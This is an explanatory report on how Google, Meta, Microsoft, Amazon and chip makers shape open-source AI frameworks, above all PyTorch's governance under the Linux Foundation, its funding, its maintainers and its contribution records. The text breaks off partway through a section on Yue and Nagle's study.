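# AI Frameworks and Corporate Control: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Their Open-Source Tools

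## How a framework ties a model to chips and clouds

A machine-learning framework is a software library that developers use to define, train and run neural networks, the kind of model behind chatbots, image recognition and most of today's other AI. The main ones are PyTorch, which began at Meta, and TensorFlow and JAX, which both began at Google. All three are free, and anyone may read, copy and change their code. Most of the companies that pay engineers to work on them make their money by selling advertising, chips or time on the computers in their data centres (the "cloud").

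The connection between the free software and those businesses is easiest to see by following one calculation from a developer's code to the machine that runs it.

### One matrix multiplication, from Python to the data centre

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (Ba Alawi, 2025) gives the example of a layer with 32 inputs and 10 outputs, which a developer declares in Python as `nn.Linear(32, 10)`. If the developer feeds it 64 examples at once, the inputs form a table $X$ with 64 rows and 32 columns. The layer's adjustable numbers, called weights, form a table $W$ with 32 rows and 10 columns. Apart from a constant added to each output, the layer computes $Y = XW$, which is 640 numbers, each a sum of 32 products. A large language model repeatedly does the same with tables thousands of columns wide.

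The Python line leaves almost all of this work to other software and the chip. PyTorch checks that the tables' dimensions match and identifies what kind of number they hold and whether they are stored in the memory of an ordinary processor or a graphics processor (GPU). It then passes the operation to a backend, the part of the framework that translates operations into instructions for one kind of chip. For an Nvidia GPU, the backend calls cuBLAS, a library of matrix routines that belongs to CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming platform. The library contains many kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a particular kind of chip, and selects one that suits the size of the tables. The kernel divides the tables into tiles, and the chip's arithmetic units process many tiles at the same time.

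PyTorch does all this as soon as the code reaches the line, which developers call eager execution. A developer can stop between any two lines and look at the numbers, and an error usually points to the line that caused it. Ba Alawi describes how early TensorFlow instead required developers to lay out the whole calculation as a graph before running it, so even a simple loop needed a special TensorFlow instruction, and mistakes surfaced late.

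A graph helps the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a chip, by giving it the whole calculation at once. The compiler can then merge the multiplication with the operation that follows, for instance, so that the chip does not write 640 numbers to memory only to read them straight back. TensorFlow and PyTorch now offer both modes. TensorFlow switched to eager execution by default in 2019, and PyTorch 2.0 added a compiler, which often writes its GPU kernels in Triton, an open language that began as doctoral work at Harvard and that OpenAI developed further. JAX relies on compilation for its speed. It passes programs to XLA, a compiler begun at Google, which produces code for GPUs and for Google's own AI chips (TPUs).

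Training needs one more thing, and it is the main reason few people would want to work without a framework. The developer has to know how to change each weight so that the network's answers improve. PyTorch keeps a record of the operations it runs. Once the network has produced its answers, a formula scores how wrong they were as a single number, the loss $L$, and the command `loss.backward()` works back through the record and calculates how $L$ would respond to a small change in every weight. This is automatic differentiation. For the layer above, if $G$ holds the derivatives of $L$ with respect to the entries of $Y$, the answer is

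$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = X^{\top} G,$$

and the layer passes $G W^{\top}$ back to the one before it. So a multiplication on the way forward brings two more on the way back, and both take the same route through backend and kernel. The program then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and starts again with new examples.

Many developers do not own the chip on which this happens. They rent a machine by the hour from Amazon, Microsoft, Google or a smaller cloud company.

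| Layer | Usual owner | Open? |
|---|---|---|
| Model code in Python | The developer | The developer decides |
| Framework and its backends | The PyTorch Foundation (PyTorch); Google (TensorFlow, JAX) | Yes |
| Compiler | Projects developed at Google (XLA), OpenAI (Triton) or Meta (PyTorch's own) | Mostly |
| Kernel library | The chip's maker | Nvidia's cuBLAS is closed; AMD's equivalent is open |
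| Chip | Nvidia, AMD, Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) | No |
| Cloud machine | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others | No; customers rent it |

The line `nn.Linear(32, 10)` names no chip and can run on hardware from any of these makers. The middle of the table ties the model to a chip, because someone must have written a backend for that chip and the kernels underneath must be fast enough to be worth using. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, who interviewed 23 practitioners for an MIT study of open-source machine-learning software, describe a similar chain from framework through compiler to chip. They quote Soumith Chintala, one of PyTorch's creators, predicting that "the next war is compilers for the frameworks".

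### Why companies pay for software they give away

A developer who trains a model with a free framework still has to pay for chips. Chip makers and cloud companies are complementors, meaning that their products gain value when they work with the framework. The PyTorch Foundation's review of 2024, *PyTorch Grows as the Dominant Open Source Framework for AI and ML*, lists its members. Of the twelve companies in the top tier at the end of that year, at least nine sold chips, chip designs or cloud time (AMD, Arm, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Huawei, IBM, Intel, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia). During the year, engineers from member companies added or improved support for Intel's GPUs and Amazon's Graviton processors, among other things. Paying for that work makes sense even though competitors can read the result, because it is hard to sell an AI chip that cannot run PyTorch.

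Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell think it plausible that the spread of TensorFlow increased the use of another free Google product, Colab, which runs users' Python code on Google's machines.

Meta benefits less directly. The PyTorch Foundation counted contributions from more than 3,500 people and 3,000 organisations in 2024, and Meta can use their improvements. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell credit the sharing of PyTorch with significant gains in Meta's face recognition and image captioning. They add that a sponsor can recruit people who already know its tools, and they found several major contributors who had started as ordinary users before the sponsor hired them. Meta evidently sees the connection to hiring, since it published *How PyTorch unlocks AI research and productization at scale* (2025) on its recruitment site.

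A company can also use a framework to influence standards, though this influence is harder to identify precisely. If its staff decide which chips the framework supports and what its default settings are, the company can favour its own plans without charging anyone or breaking any licence.

Business calculation is probably not the only reason for all this. In his farewell post *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* (2025), Chintala thanks Mark Zuckerberg and the former technology chief Mike Schroepfer for believing that open-sourcing "is a sound business strategy". Yet when an interviewer once asked him why Facebook sponsored PyTorch, he answered that its research lab had a single agenda, "to solve AI". Facebook could have had both motives. The evidence for the business motives comes from interviews and individual examples, which show that the returns exist but not how large they are.

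### Why developers end up on the same framework

In 2016 developers were still split among TensorFlow, Theano, MXNet, Caffe2, Torch and others. A few years later, all 23 people Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell interviewed used PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. Much of the early consolidation was due to ease of use. Several interviewees had found TensorFlow's graphs confusing and moved to PyTorch for its eager execution, which TensorFlow later adopted.

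After that, a framework's popularity became a reason to choose it. A researcher who wants to build on someone else's model will usually use the framework it was written in. Help is also easier to find for a popular framework. A PyTorch user can typically solve a technical problem with one web search. When the two authors tried this with problems in Fast Downward, a leading open tool for automated planning, they mostly had to turn to its own forum. Employers look for people who know the common tool, so students learn it. Chip makers have a limited number of engineers and tend to write their first backend for the framework with the most users, which gives developers another reason to pick it.

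Model libraries reinforce developers' dependence on a framework. Hugging Face runs the main public site for sharing AI models and maintains Transformers, a library of standard model definitions. In *Transformers v5* (2025), the company announced that it was ending support for TensorFlow and for Flax, a neural-network library built on JAX, and making PyTorch the only backend. Developers were then installing Transformers more than 3 million times a day, up from 20,000 five years earlier, and had shared over 750,000 sets of trained weights compatible with it. Several popular programs for serving models to users can use its model definitions directly. A lab that wants outsiders to run its new model on the day of release therefore has a strong reason to provide a PyTorch version, whatever framework it used for training. However, Hugging Face said it was working with partners to keep its models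 compatible with JAX.

A framework ties a model less closely to particular chips and clouds once the model is trained. The program llama.cpp runs models on ordinary computers without PyTorch, from files in the GGUF format. According to a summary on news.baeke.info (2026), the number of repositories declaring the gguf library grew 464% over seven months, against 16% for transformers. GGUF may well have started from a much lower base, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a framework dominant in training is dominant everywhere.

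### How much developers use each framework

There is no public count of how much AI training runs on each framework. The available figures count other things, which largely explains why they disagree.

PyTorch's lead is largest in research papers. In June 2022, it accounted for 62% of implementations on Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to their published code, compared with 7% for TensorFlow and 1% for JAX, according to Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell. Excluding the 30% that fell outside these three raises PyTorch's share to 89%, so the same data can support very different figures. The series ended when the site shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera. The PyTorch Foundation, which exists partly to promote PyTorch, cites the Linux Foundation's 2024 annual report in putting its share at "over 70%" of AI research implementations.

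Two higher figures circulate widely, but neither source shows a count. JetBrains' *PyTorch vs. TensorFlow* (2026), a guide from a maker of programming tools, states that PyTorch powers 85% of deep learning papers presented at top AI conferences. It links to *TensorFlow vs PyTorch*, a post on the blog of the web-hosting company Leapcell, in which Hayes writes that around 85% of deep-learning papers use PyTorch, without saying who counted them or over what period. Hayes does not mention top conferences in that sentence, so JetBrains' claim is more specific than its source. The other figure appears in Chintala's farewell post of November 2025, where he describes taking PyTorch "from nothing to 90%+ adoption in AI". He led the project for almost eight years and is well placed to judge, but he does not say what the 90% is a share of. In the Papers with Code data, PyTorch's share ranges from 62%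 to 89%, depending on the denominator, so 85% is believable as a rough description of research, while "90%+" is just above the range. Neither figure supports a claim about AI as a whole.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) counts which libraries people load in their code on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. PyTorch has been overtaking TensorFlow there since late 2023, although TensorFlow still leads in the total over all years. JetBrains reports that more than 220,000 models on Hugging Face work with PyTorch and about 15,000 with TensorFlow, but it cites no specific source for these figures.

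Download counts are probably the least useful measure. pepy.tech's *torch* page showed about 87 million downloads of PyTorch in 30 days around the start of June 2026. PyPI Stats' *torch* page showed 57 million a few weeks earlier. Both counts can include automated downloads, so a test server that reinstalls PyTorch after every change to a program may add more to the total than a thousand new users.

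Framework use inside companies is much more mixed. *The State of Production ML in 2025*, a survey by the Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning, found that 35% of respondents mainly used PyTorch or one of two libraries built on it, 33% scikit-learn, a library for older statistical methods, 6% TensorFlow and 1% JAX. Scikit-learn's share fits the respondents' work, since just over half reported forecasting demand, which often needs no neural network. At most 135 people answered, so the gap between PyTorch and scikit-learn means little. The PyTorch Foundation also cites a 63% "adoption rate" in model training, from a Linux Foundation report on generative AI, but this is not a market share because an organisation can adopt several frameworks.

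TensorFlow leads PyTorch by a few measures. JetBrains cites market shares of 37% for TensorFlow and 25% for PyTorch, taken from 6sense, a firm that sells data on which companies use which software. In IT Brand Pulse's *Brand Leader Report AI Model Development Frameworks March 2026* (2026), TensorFlow won 37.8% of votes for "market leader" and PyTorch 31.9%. But that poll measures reputation, and a list of companies gives a firm with one old TensorFlow program the same weight as a firm that trains large models every week.

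### What the leading labs use

These measures don't account for how much computing power is used with each framework, which matters a great deal for the largest models. JAX, the clearest case, had 1% of paper implementations in 2022. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell already thought that figure understated its standing, because Google's lab DeepMind had publicly adopted it. Google later trained its Gemini models with JAX on TPUs. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also built the training software for its first released model, Grok-1, on JAX.

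Meta uses PyTorch, and OpenAI announced in January 2020 that it would standardize on PyTorch. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and in September 2025 it traced one fault in Claude's answers to the XLA compiler for TPUs. Its use of XLA doesn't show which framework it uses, because both JAX and PyTorch can run on TPUs through XLA. Chintala says that PyTorch is in production at virtually every major AI company. This can be true even though Google uses JAX, because a company can train its largest models in one framework and do other work in another.

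### The right to use a framework and the power to direct it

PyTorch's standard BSD-3-Clause licence gives everyone access rights. A start-up that designs a new AI chip, for example, can copy the whole framework, write a backend for the chip and sell the two together without asking permission.

But the start-up's customers want the chip to work with the ordinary version of PyTorch. PyTorch's maintainers, who can accept or reject changes, would have to accept the ones the chip needs and avoid later ones that would break its backend. The licence doesn't give the start-up any power over these decisions, which is known as a control right. The start-up could make a fork, its own version of PyTorch, but it would have to merge every new official release into the fork for as long as its customers expected to run current models. The more it has already spent on the backend, the more it stands to lose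 from a decision it cannot influence, a risk economists call hold-up.

Users set some limits on whoever controls a framework. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell observe that sponsors find it very difficult to impose an unpopular change on an open-source project, and cite Facebook's failed attempt to change the licence terms of React, its library for building web pages. Control over a framework also does not extend to the hardware and software it runs on. PyTorch's maintainers can decide which chips the official version supports, but they cannot open up Nvidia's cuBLAS library or lower the price of a GPU. Nvidia would own CUDA even if it had no say in PyTorch.

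## Meta and PyTorch before and after the Linux Foundation

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, started PyTorch in 2016 and held nearly all the control rights over it for its first six years. The company owned the project's name and employed most of its maintainers. In September 2022 it transferred PyTorch to a foundation whose board includes several of Meta's competitors. Meta's special voting rights on that board expired in 2025, but the company still employs many of the people who write PyTorch and pays for much of its testing.

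### How PyTorch grew inside Facebook

Facebook developed PyTorch at FAIR, its AI research lab, and released it to the public in January 2017. Chintala had worked on Torch, an older library whose users had to program in Lua, a language few researchers needed for anything else. PyTorch offered similar tools in Python, which most researchers already knew.

PyTorch's developers wanted it for their own experiments. In *Leaving Meta and PyTorch*, Chintala recalls working in those years on image generation, object detection and bots that played the video game StarCraft. He did almost every job on PyTorch, from design to documentation. He also remembers a graduate student who approached him at the NeurIPS conference in 2017, having struggled for three years and then made enough progress in three months with PyTorch to graduate. PyTorch's eager execution won over many other users.

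Facebook's products ran on a separate framework, Caffe2, until the company merged it into PyTorch in 2018, which let researchers and product engineers use the same tool. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* reports that by the time of the transfer to the Linux Foundation, PyTorch had thousands of contributors, who had built more than 150,000 projects on it.

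Mark Zuckerberg has told investors several times why Meta gives away infrastructure software. On an earnings call in April 2023, he argued that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have a reason to keep some of theirs private because they sell cloud computing, which Meta did not (Rev, 2023). Meta was better off "if the industry standardizes on the basic tools that we're using", he said, because it could then benefit from other people's improvements. He was speaking about infrastructure in general, but *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) quotes him telling shareholders in 2023 that the wide use of PyTorch had "been very valuable for us", since it made outside research easier for Meta to use.

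Zuckerberg returned to the subject on the following February's call, describing a long-standing strategy of open-sourcing general infrastructure, including PyTorch, while keeping products proprietary (Meta, 2024). According to VentureBeat's *Inside Meta's AI strategy*, he also said that open-source software is typically more secure and cheaper to run because outside developers examine and improve it.

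He was defending Meta's spending to investors, and he put no figure on the gains in these passages. Such gains are plausible, though, because when a university group publishes a new method as PyTorch code, Meta's engineers can try it the same day without translating it from another framework.

### Who could merge a change

Before the transfer, developers outside Meta could propose changes to PyTorch but depended on Meta to accept them. Most maintainers were Meta employees. Meta also kept an internal copy of PyTorch for its own products. A Meta employee had to import each outside proposal into this copy and run the company's tests on it before the change could go into the public version. If a chip maker's engineer proposed a change that failed one of those tests, the engineer usually needed someone at Meta to explain the problem.

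People outside Meta can now merge changes to PyTorch. In June 2026, maintainers' duties included reviewing and merging proposals for their part of the code (PyTorch, 2026). Jeff Daily is one of the two active maintainers for AMD's GPUs, and PyTorch's blog lists him among AMD's staff.

The same blog post lists Xiaobing Zhang and Jiong Gong under AMD. Two people with those names also maintain PyTorch's module for MKLDNN, a library of kernels that Intel, AMD's competitor, developed for its own processors. If they are the same people, AMD now employs two of the module's three active maintainers. Maintainers keep their authority when they change employers.

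These rules don't settle what happens when a change that AMD's staff merged breaks something in Meta's internal copy. If Meta's engineers can have the change reversed for that reason, Meta keeps an informal veto over the public version.

### What Meta handed over in 2022

Zuckerberg announced the transfer in September 2022. The new PyTorch Foundation became part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects and draws its members largely from the technology industry. Meta named six companies for the first board: AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Nvidia and Meta. Osborne lists nine, adding Hugging Face, IBM and Intel, which probably joined soon afterwards.

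Meta promised the code and the way developers worked on it would stay the same. It had committed hundreds of engineers to PyTorch and said it would keep investing. The transfer therefore changed who owned and oversaw the project, but Meta's engineers still wrote most of the code.

Owning PyTorch mainly means owning its name. The Linux Foundation or its subsidiary LF Projects holds the trademark, and the PyTorch Foundation manages the website, the social media accounts and the GitHub repository. Companies that join keep their own copyrights and patents. If a company falls out with the maintainers, the licence lets it fork the code, but it can't simply call the result PyTorch. Before 2022 Meta could have used the name to prevent a rival version from succeeding, but it no longer can.

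### Who sits on the board

Companies buy their seats on the foundation's governing board. The current terms are in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, which includes the charter as amended in January 2026.

| Membership class | Annual fee | Seats on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, with a two-year commitment | One for each member |
| Gold | $150,000 | One for every three members, and at least one |
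| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | One for every ten members, at least one and at most three |
| Associate (nonprofits only) | None | One at most, if the board chooses to fill it |

The February 2025 charter had only two paying classes, Premier (now Platinum) and General. Gold membership gives a mid-sized company a better chance of a seat than General membership did, but doesn't guarantee one, because Gold and Silver members can only nominate candidates and the board picks their representatives.

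Members must also belong to the Linux Foundation itself. A start-up with 40 employees would pay $5,000 a year for each membership, or $10,000 in total. It could then nominate an employee for one of the Silver seats, while Platinum members such as AMD and Nvidia each appoint someone directly.

The board approves the budget, elects officers and protects the trademark. It has to meet only twice a year, and its meetings are private unless a majority decides otherwise. Each representative has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions. Amending the charter requires a two-thirds vote of the whole board and the Linux Foundation's approval.

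The charter bars the board from managing PyTorch's code. Board members can't change the licence, the rules for contributing or how someone becomes a maintainer. But four-fifths of the board can remove or replace the lead maintainer, who heads the technical side of the project. On a board of 15, that would take 12 votes, so four members could prevent it.

A second body, the Technical Advisory Council, connects the business and technical sides. Each Platinum member appoints one representative, Gold members elect others, and each software project the foundation has admitted to the council has one. The council works on a common technical vision and recommends where the governing board should spend money, but it does not decide which changes go into PyTorch. Its chair also sits on the board.

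### How Meta's majority shrank to one vote

Meta did not start out as an equal member. Under the voting rules in the Linux Foundation's *The PyTorch Foundation Charter* (2025), Meta had 1.2 times as many votes as all the other member representatives together for the first year from September 14, 2022. If the others held $N$ votes, Meta's share was

$$\frac{1.2N}{N + 1.2N} \approx 55\%.$$

Meta could therefore win any ordinary vote alone, although companies were already describing the foundation as neutral. From September 2024, Meta's multiplier was 0.8, which gave it about 44% of the vote, so it needed support from at least one other member to pass anything. It could still block a charter amendment or the removal of a lead maintainer who worked for Meta. The 2025 charter has no rule for September 2023 to September 2024, so Meta's share in that year is unclear.

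Since September 14, 2025, Meta has had one vote like everyone else, which gives it the same formal power over the foundation as Nvidia or Google. The remaining differences in their influence come from the staff and hardware each company pays for.

### The core maintainers and their employers

A small group of core maintainers makes the most important technical decisions. They discuss roadmaps, approve new modules, appoint other maintainers and settle disputes. PyTorch's *Core Maintainer Meeting Aug 15th, 2025* (2025) names seven core maintainers. Three years after the transfer, five of the seven worked for Meta: Soumith Chintala, Edward Yang, Gregory Chanan, Nikita Shulga and Alban Desmaison. Piotr Bialecki worked for Nvidia, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov had left Meta and co-founded Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for customers.

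Chintala was PyTorch's lead maintainer. In his farewell post, he calls his job "one of the AI industry's most leveraged seats" and writes that every major AI company and hardware vendor was on speed dial. He had tried to leave once before, moving to robotics in 2020, but returned in 2022 after three of the people running PyTorch had left. This time he began planning his exit with his manager a year ahead, and left only when he believed the team could solve its problems without him.

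Chintala left Meta in November 2025 but remained PyTorch's lead maintainer. PyTorch (2025) named him in its notice for the core maintainers' December meeting, and in April 2026 its list of maintainers (2019) still gave his title as "Lead Core Maintainer (BDFL)". "BDFL" is an old programmers' joke that stands for "benevolent dictator for life". For about six months, the person with the highest technical authority over PyTorch did not work for Meta.

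That ended on May 2, 2026. After Chintala said he wanted to step down, the core maintainers met and elected Desmaison, according to PyTorch's *Lead Core Maintainer Change*. The programme for April's PyTorch Conference Europe (2026) lists Meta as the employer of both Desmaison and Yang. By June the maintainers had dropped "BDFL" from the role's title.

The charter reserves "any removal or replacement" of the lead maintainer for the board, with a four-fifths majority, but the announcement mentions only the maintainers' vote. The board may have approved the change separately, or the maintainers may think the clause covers only a forced removal. Nobody had to settle the question because the candidate was popular and the predecessor was willing to step down, but it would matter a great deal in a dispute over the job.

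### Who pays for the engineers and the testing machines

Employers pay the engineers who work on PyTorch, so even with one vote on the board, Meta can influence where the project goes by deciding what its engineers work on. A competitor that wants different priorities has to assign engineers of its own. Meta's PyTorch team publishes its plans every six months, and those for the first half of 2026 cover the compiler, training across many machines, performance, documentation, phones and other small devices, and the testing system. Meta says the team weighs the needs of its own users together with those of the wider community, and that it removed a few references to internal systems before publishing.

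Testing is the other large expense. PyTorch has to work on many kinds of chips and operating systems, so each proposed change triggers automatic tests on a large number of rented or donated machines. In the foundation's review of 2025, Luca Antiga, chair of the Technical Advisory Council and chief technology officer of Lightning AI, puts the cost at more than $1.5 million a month. PyTorch Foundation (2026) reports that Meta and Amazon Web Services pay the most, followed by Nvidia, AMD and others.

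Membership fees could not cover the cost of testing. A Platinum member's annual fee pays for about a week of tests. The foundation had twelve members in its top tier at the end of 2024. At today's rate, twelve would pay a total of $4.2 million a year, enough for less than three months of tests. If Meta or Amazon withdrew its machines, the other companies would have to replace them directly or the maintainers would have to test less. Two of the council's five working groups are trying to cut the cost and share it among more companies and clouds.

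Meta's budget is therefore a risk to the project. In April 2026, the company told employees that it would lay off 10% of them, about 8,000 people, on May 20 and leave 6,000 open jobs unfilled (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*). There seems to be no public account of whether any of the people laid off worked on PyTorch. The team still exists, since it published an update on October 21 about TorchTitan, its library for training large models.

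Development did not slow either. Simpson (2026) writes in *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* that PyTorch had three releases in the third quarter of 2026, compared with four in all of 2025, and that contributors closed more than 3,000 issues in a single month. Those figures include work by every company involved, so they don't rule out cuts at Meta, but they make it unlikely that the layoffs seriously damaged the project in the short run.

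### From one project to six

The foundation looked after only PyTorch until May 2025, when it began to accept other projects. It has since added five:

- vLLM, which runs trained language models for many users at once
- DeepSpeed, which began at Microsoft and helps to train large models on many GPUs
- Ray, which spreads data processing, training and other work over many machines
- Helion, a language for writing kernels
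- Safetensors, a file format for storing a model's weights more safely

vLLM and DeepSpeed joined in May 2025 and Ray that September. Helion and Safetensors followed in 2026. The foundation also gained 16 members in 2025, including Dell, Qualcomm and the data company Snowflake. In February 2026 it appointed Mark Collier as executive director, while his predecessor, Matt White, became chief technology officer, according to a newsletter from the PyTorch Foundation (2026).

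The new projects extend the foundation's work from training models to running them, where much of the competition between chip makers now takes place. According to Simpson, vLLM, for example, ran the model Kimi K3 as fast per GPU on AMD's MI355X chips as on Nvidia's B300. It also generated text with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at a rate within 6% of that of DeepSeek's own software. A cloud company that can get such results from shared software has less need to write its own, and AMD has a better chance of selling chips to customers who started out on Nvidia's.

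Growth has only slightly changed the balance of power inside the foundation. A project admitted to the Technical Advisory Council gets one vote there, which gives its developers some influence over spending recommendations. The governing board approves the budget, and the council's chair represents all the projects on it. The companies hold nearly all the other seats.

### Why companies give their AI software to foundations

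Osborne, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, investigated why companies give up legal control of valuable AI projects, as Meta did with PyTorch. He studied 43 projects that their owners donated between May 2018 and October 2022. PyTorch was one, and the other 42 went to the LF AI & Data Foundation, also part of the Linux Foundation. He collected 40 of the pitches that donors made before the donations and 37 blog posts published afterwards. Maintainers of 16 projects answered a questionnaire, and he interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees.

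All 16 respondents said attracting new contributors was important. Wider adoption mattered to 88%, help from the foundation with marketing and similar work to 87%, open governance to 81%, the company's reputation to 75%, faster development to 69%, and influence over industry standards to 63%. Each respondent accounts for about six percentage points, so the order in the middle of the list means little.

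The interviews help explain why donating a project might attract contributors even though its code is already open. A maintainer of Ludwig, a tool that began at Uber, said that companies prefer not to contribute to a project started by a possible competitor. Because of the hold-up problem, a company may not want to pay for improvements to software that Uber could later steer against it. Clients of the consultancy behind Kedro, a tool for organising data-science code, had a similar worry and asked what would happen to the tool if the team disappeared.

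Developers pushed for the donation in 38% of the questionnaire responses, while managers made the decision in 44%. Ludwig's creator, who called the project his "baby", wanted it to survive after he left Uber. Developers at the consultancy were glad to use Slack and Discord, which their employer had made difficult.

The evidence for PyTorch is much thinner because none of its maintainers answered the questionnaire. Several people from other projects guessed at Meta's motives. Some thought Meta wanted the new board members to invest more in PyTorch, which is consistent with Amazon, Nvidia and AMD now paying for tests. Others believed Meta wanted to make PyTorch the industry standard at TensorFlow's expense. One Kedro maintainer said the donation "was actually made to destroy TensorFlow", and an Elyra maintainer called it "a death knell". Osborne also thinks standard-setting mattered more than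 recruitment for PyTorch, since it already had a large community. That is reasonable, and it fits Zuckerberg's remarks about standardising the industry's tools. But PyTorch was already well ahead of TensorFlow in research by mid-2022, so the donation can't explain that lead.

The study has other limits, most of which Osborne acknowledges. He worked as a research contractor for the Linux Foundation at the time, although a British public research council funded the study independently. He coded the interviews alone, then checked his findings with his interviewees. Companies may also keep some of their motives to themselves, and they are unlikely to admit in a pitch to a foundation that they want to hurt a rival. Osborne studied only companies that donated their projects. Comparing them with companies that kept theirs, as Google did with TensorFlow, would better show which motives lead to a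 donation.

Donating a project doesn't guarantee the results donors hope for. One Elyra maintainer told Osborne that the original inventors had remained in charge of every project he had seen. A Kedro maintainer had rejected outside contributions because they weren't good enough, and Ludwig's creator said that training newcomers took company time and money. Osborne also cites other researchers' finding that overall activity at PyTorch did not rise after the transfer.

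## What the contribution records show about giving up control

GitHub, the site that hosts PyTorch's code, keeps a public record of every change to it. Changes are saved in sets called commits, each with the author's name and the date. Researchers can use these records to work out how much of PyTorch outside companies wrote while Meta controlled it, and whether they contributed more once Meta began to give up that control. Outside companies did contribute more, and chip makers account for nearly all of the increase, but it is much harder to establish that the transfer of control caused it.

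### Who wrote the code while one company was in charge

Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects*, counted commits to PyTorch, TensorFlow and Hugging Face's Transformers. ("Co-opetition" is a management term for cooperation between rivals.) The data stop on September 12, 2022, the day Meta announced the PyTorch transfer, so each project had a single company in charge throughout the period. The team identified each contributor's employer from the commit's email address where possible, and otherwise from GitHub profiles and web searches.

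In each project, the host company's employees made about 80% of the commits. The table shows the shares for the two frameworks, counting only work by people with a known corporate employer. "Lines" means the net number of lines of code each company changed.

| Company | PyTorch: commits | PyTorch: lines | TensorFlow: commits | TensorFlow: lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 84% | 84% | Not in top ten | Not in top ten |
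| Google | 1% | 1% | 85% | 34% |
| Quansight | 5% | 4% | Not in top ten | Not in top ten |
| Nvidia | 3% | 4% | 3% | 15% |
| Microsoft | 2% | 4% | Under 1% | 2% |
| Intel | 1% | 1% | 3% | 12% |
| AMD | 1% | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| IBM | 1% | Under 1% | 2% | 9% |

Volunteers and people with no identifiable employer made about 7% of all commits to PyTorch and 14% of those to TensorFlow. Including their commits lowers Meta's share of PyTorch commits to roughly 78% and Google's share of TensorFlow commits to 73%.

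Google's 34% share of lines is the odd figure. Net lines are a poor measure of effort, because a chip maker can add thousands by importing a library in one commit, and an engineer who tidies old code may have a negative count. Still, the gap is a good reason not to say that Google wrote 85% of TensorFlow.

Meta's 84% share of corporate commits probably understates its role in PyTorch. Quansight, the second-largest contributor, is a consultancy that Meta paid to work on PyTorch. One of its developers told the researchers that anyone watching the two companies' engineers would probably assume "they were all one big team". If Meta funded all of Quansight's commits, it paid for about 89% of corporate commits.

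The work also depended on few people. Half of PyTorch's commits came from 43 developers, half of TensorFlow's from 78, and half of Transformers' from five.

Osborne and colleagues then drew a network for each project and year, linking two companies if their developers had changed the same file during the same release cycle. In PyTorch and TensorFlow, many outside companies were linked to each other. In Transformers, they were linked mainly to Hugging Face. Degree centralisation, which measures this pattern, is 0 if every company has the same number of links and 1 if one company is linked to all the others and they have no links to each other. In 2022 it was 0.44 for PyTorch, 0.50 for TensorFlow and 0.80 for Transformers.

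PyTorch's figure had been 0.73 in 2018, so its network was becoming less centred on one company well before the transfer. The change is only suggestive, because the number of companies in the network also fell from 26 to 16, and two engineers can edit the same file without talking to each other.

### How outsiders described the host's power

Of the 350 outside contributors invited to an interview, ten accepted. One, an engineer who had worked on PyTorch for a GPU maker, described meeting privately with Meta's PyTorch team every two weeks so that both sides could discuss unreleased products. When an AMD bug slowed the engineer's team down, they would ask Meta to keep AMD's changes within AMD's own part of the code. Developers outside these meetings found it hard even to comment on chip makers' public proposals, which referred to information they had never seen.

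Several interviewees worried about licences. Hugging Face had replaced the open licence of text-generation-inference, its program for running language models, with a restrictive one, without consulting contributors. A handful of companies forked the program, including one interviewee's start-up, which also stopped contributing to Hugging Face's other projects. A contributor to TensorFlow complained that outsiders couldn't see Google's overall plan for it.

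Interviewees viewed Meta much more favorably. They praised the discussions with PyTorch's maintainers, and one said he would never have guessed that the project came from Facebook. None of the quoted interviewees described Meta using its control against an outside company. Ten interviews can't prove that this never happened, but any effect of the transfer probably had more to do with Meta's possible future conduct than its past conduct.

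### Why a chip maker might hold back

Suppose a chip maker is considering spending \$10 million on a PyTorch backend. If PyTorch continues to support the chip, the backend will earn the company \$15 million. If Meta later drops that support, the backend will be worth only \$2 million, and the \$10 million will already be gone. No contract can cover every future change to the code. If $q$ is the probability that Meta stops cooperating, the investment is worthwhile only if

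$$15(1-q) + 2q > 10,$$

which means that $q$ must be below about 38%. Meta doesn't have to threaten anyone for the company to decide against the backend.

Suppose an app developer can spend the same amount on making PyTorch faster for its own product and also get a return of \$15 million. The product depends on PyTorch's general commands, which rarely change, and the licence lets the developer keep using the code. If falling out with Meta would reduce the return only to \$13 million, the developer should invest whatever the value of $q$.

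These numbers are invented, but Yue and Nagle (2025) tested the same argument on PyTorch in *Igniting Innovation*. They took it from work by the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore on who should own an asset that several firms depend on. Yue and Nagle treat chip makers as complementors and app developers as users. They also count cloud companies as users, even though PyTorch makes cloud time more valuable, because cloud companies have less need than chip makers for code written for a particular chip. This is debatable for Amazon, which also designs chips.

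If the transfer lowered $q$, chip makers should have contributed more afterwards, and users' contributions should have changed much less. Meta might have contributed less because it could no longer be sure of deciding what happened to its investment.

### How Yue and Nagle measured the change

Yue and Nagle collected the commits to PyTorch's main repository and 72 related repositories from April 2020 to September 2023. The 4,138 contributors included 1,402 people at Meta and 569 at other companies, of whom 265 worked for chip makers. The remaining 2,167 were affiliated with a university or had no affiliation that the researchers could identify.

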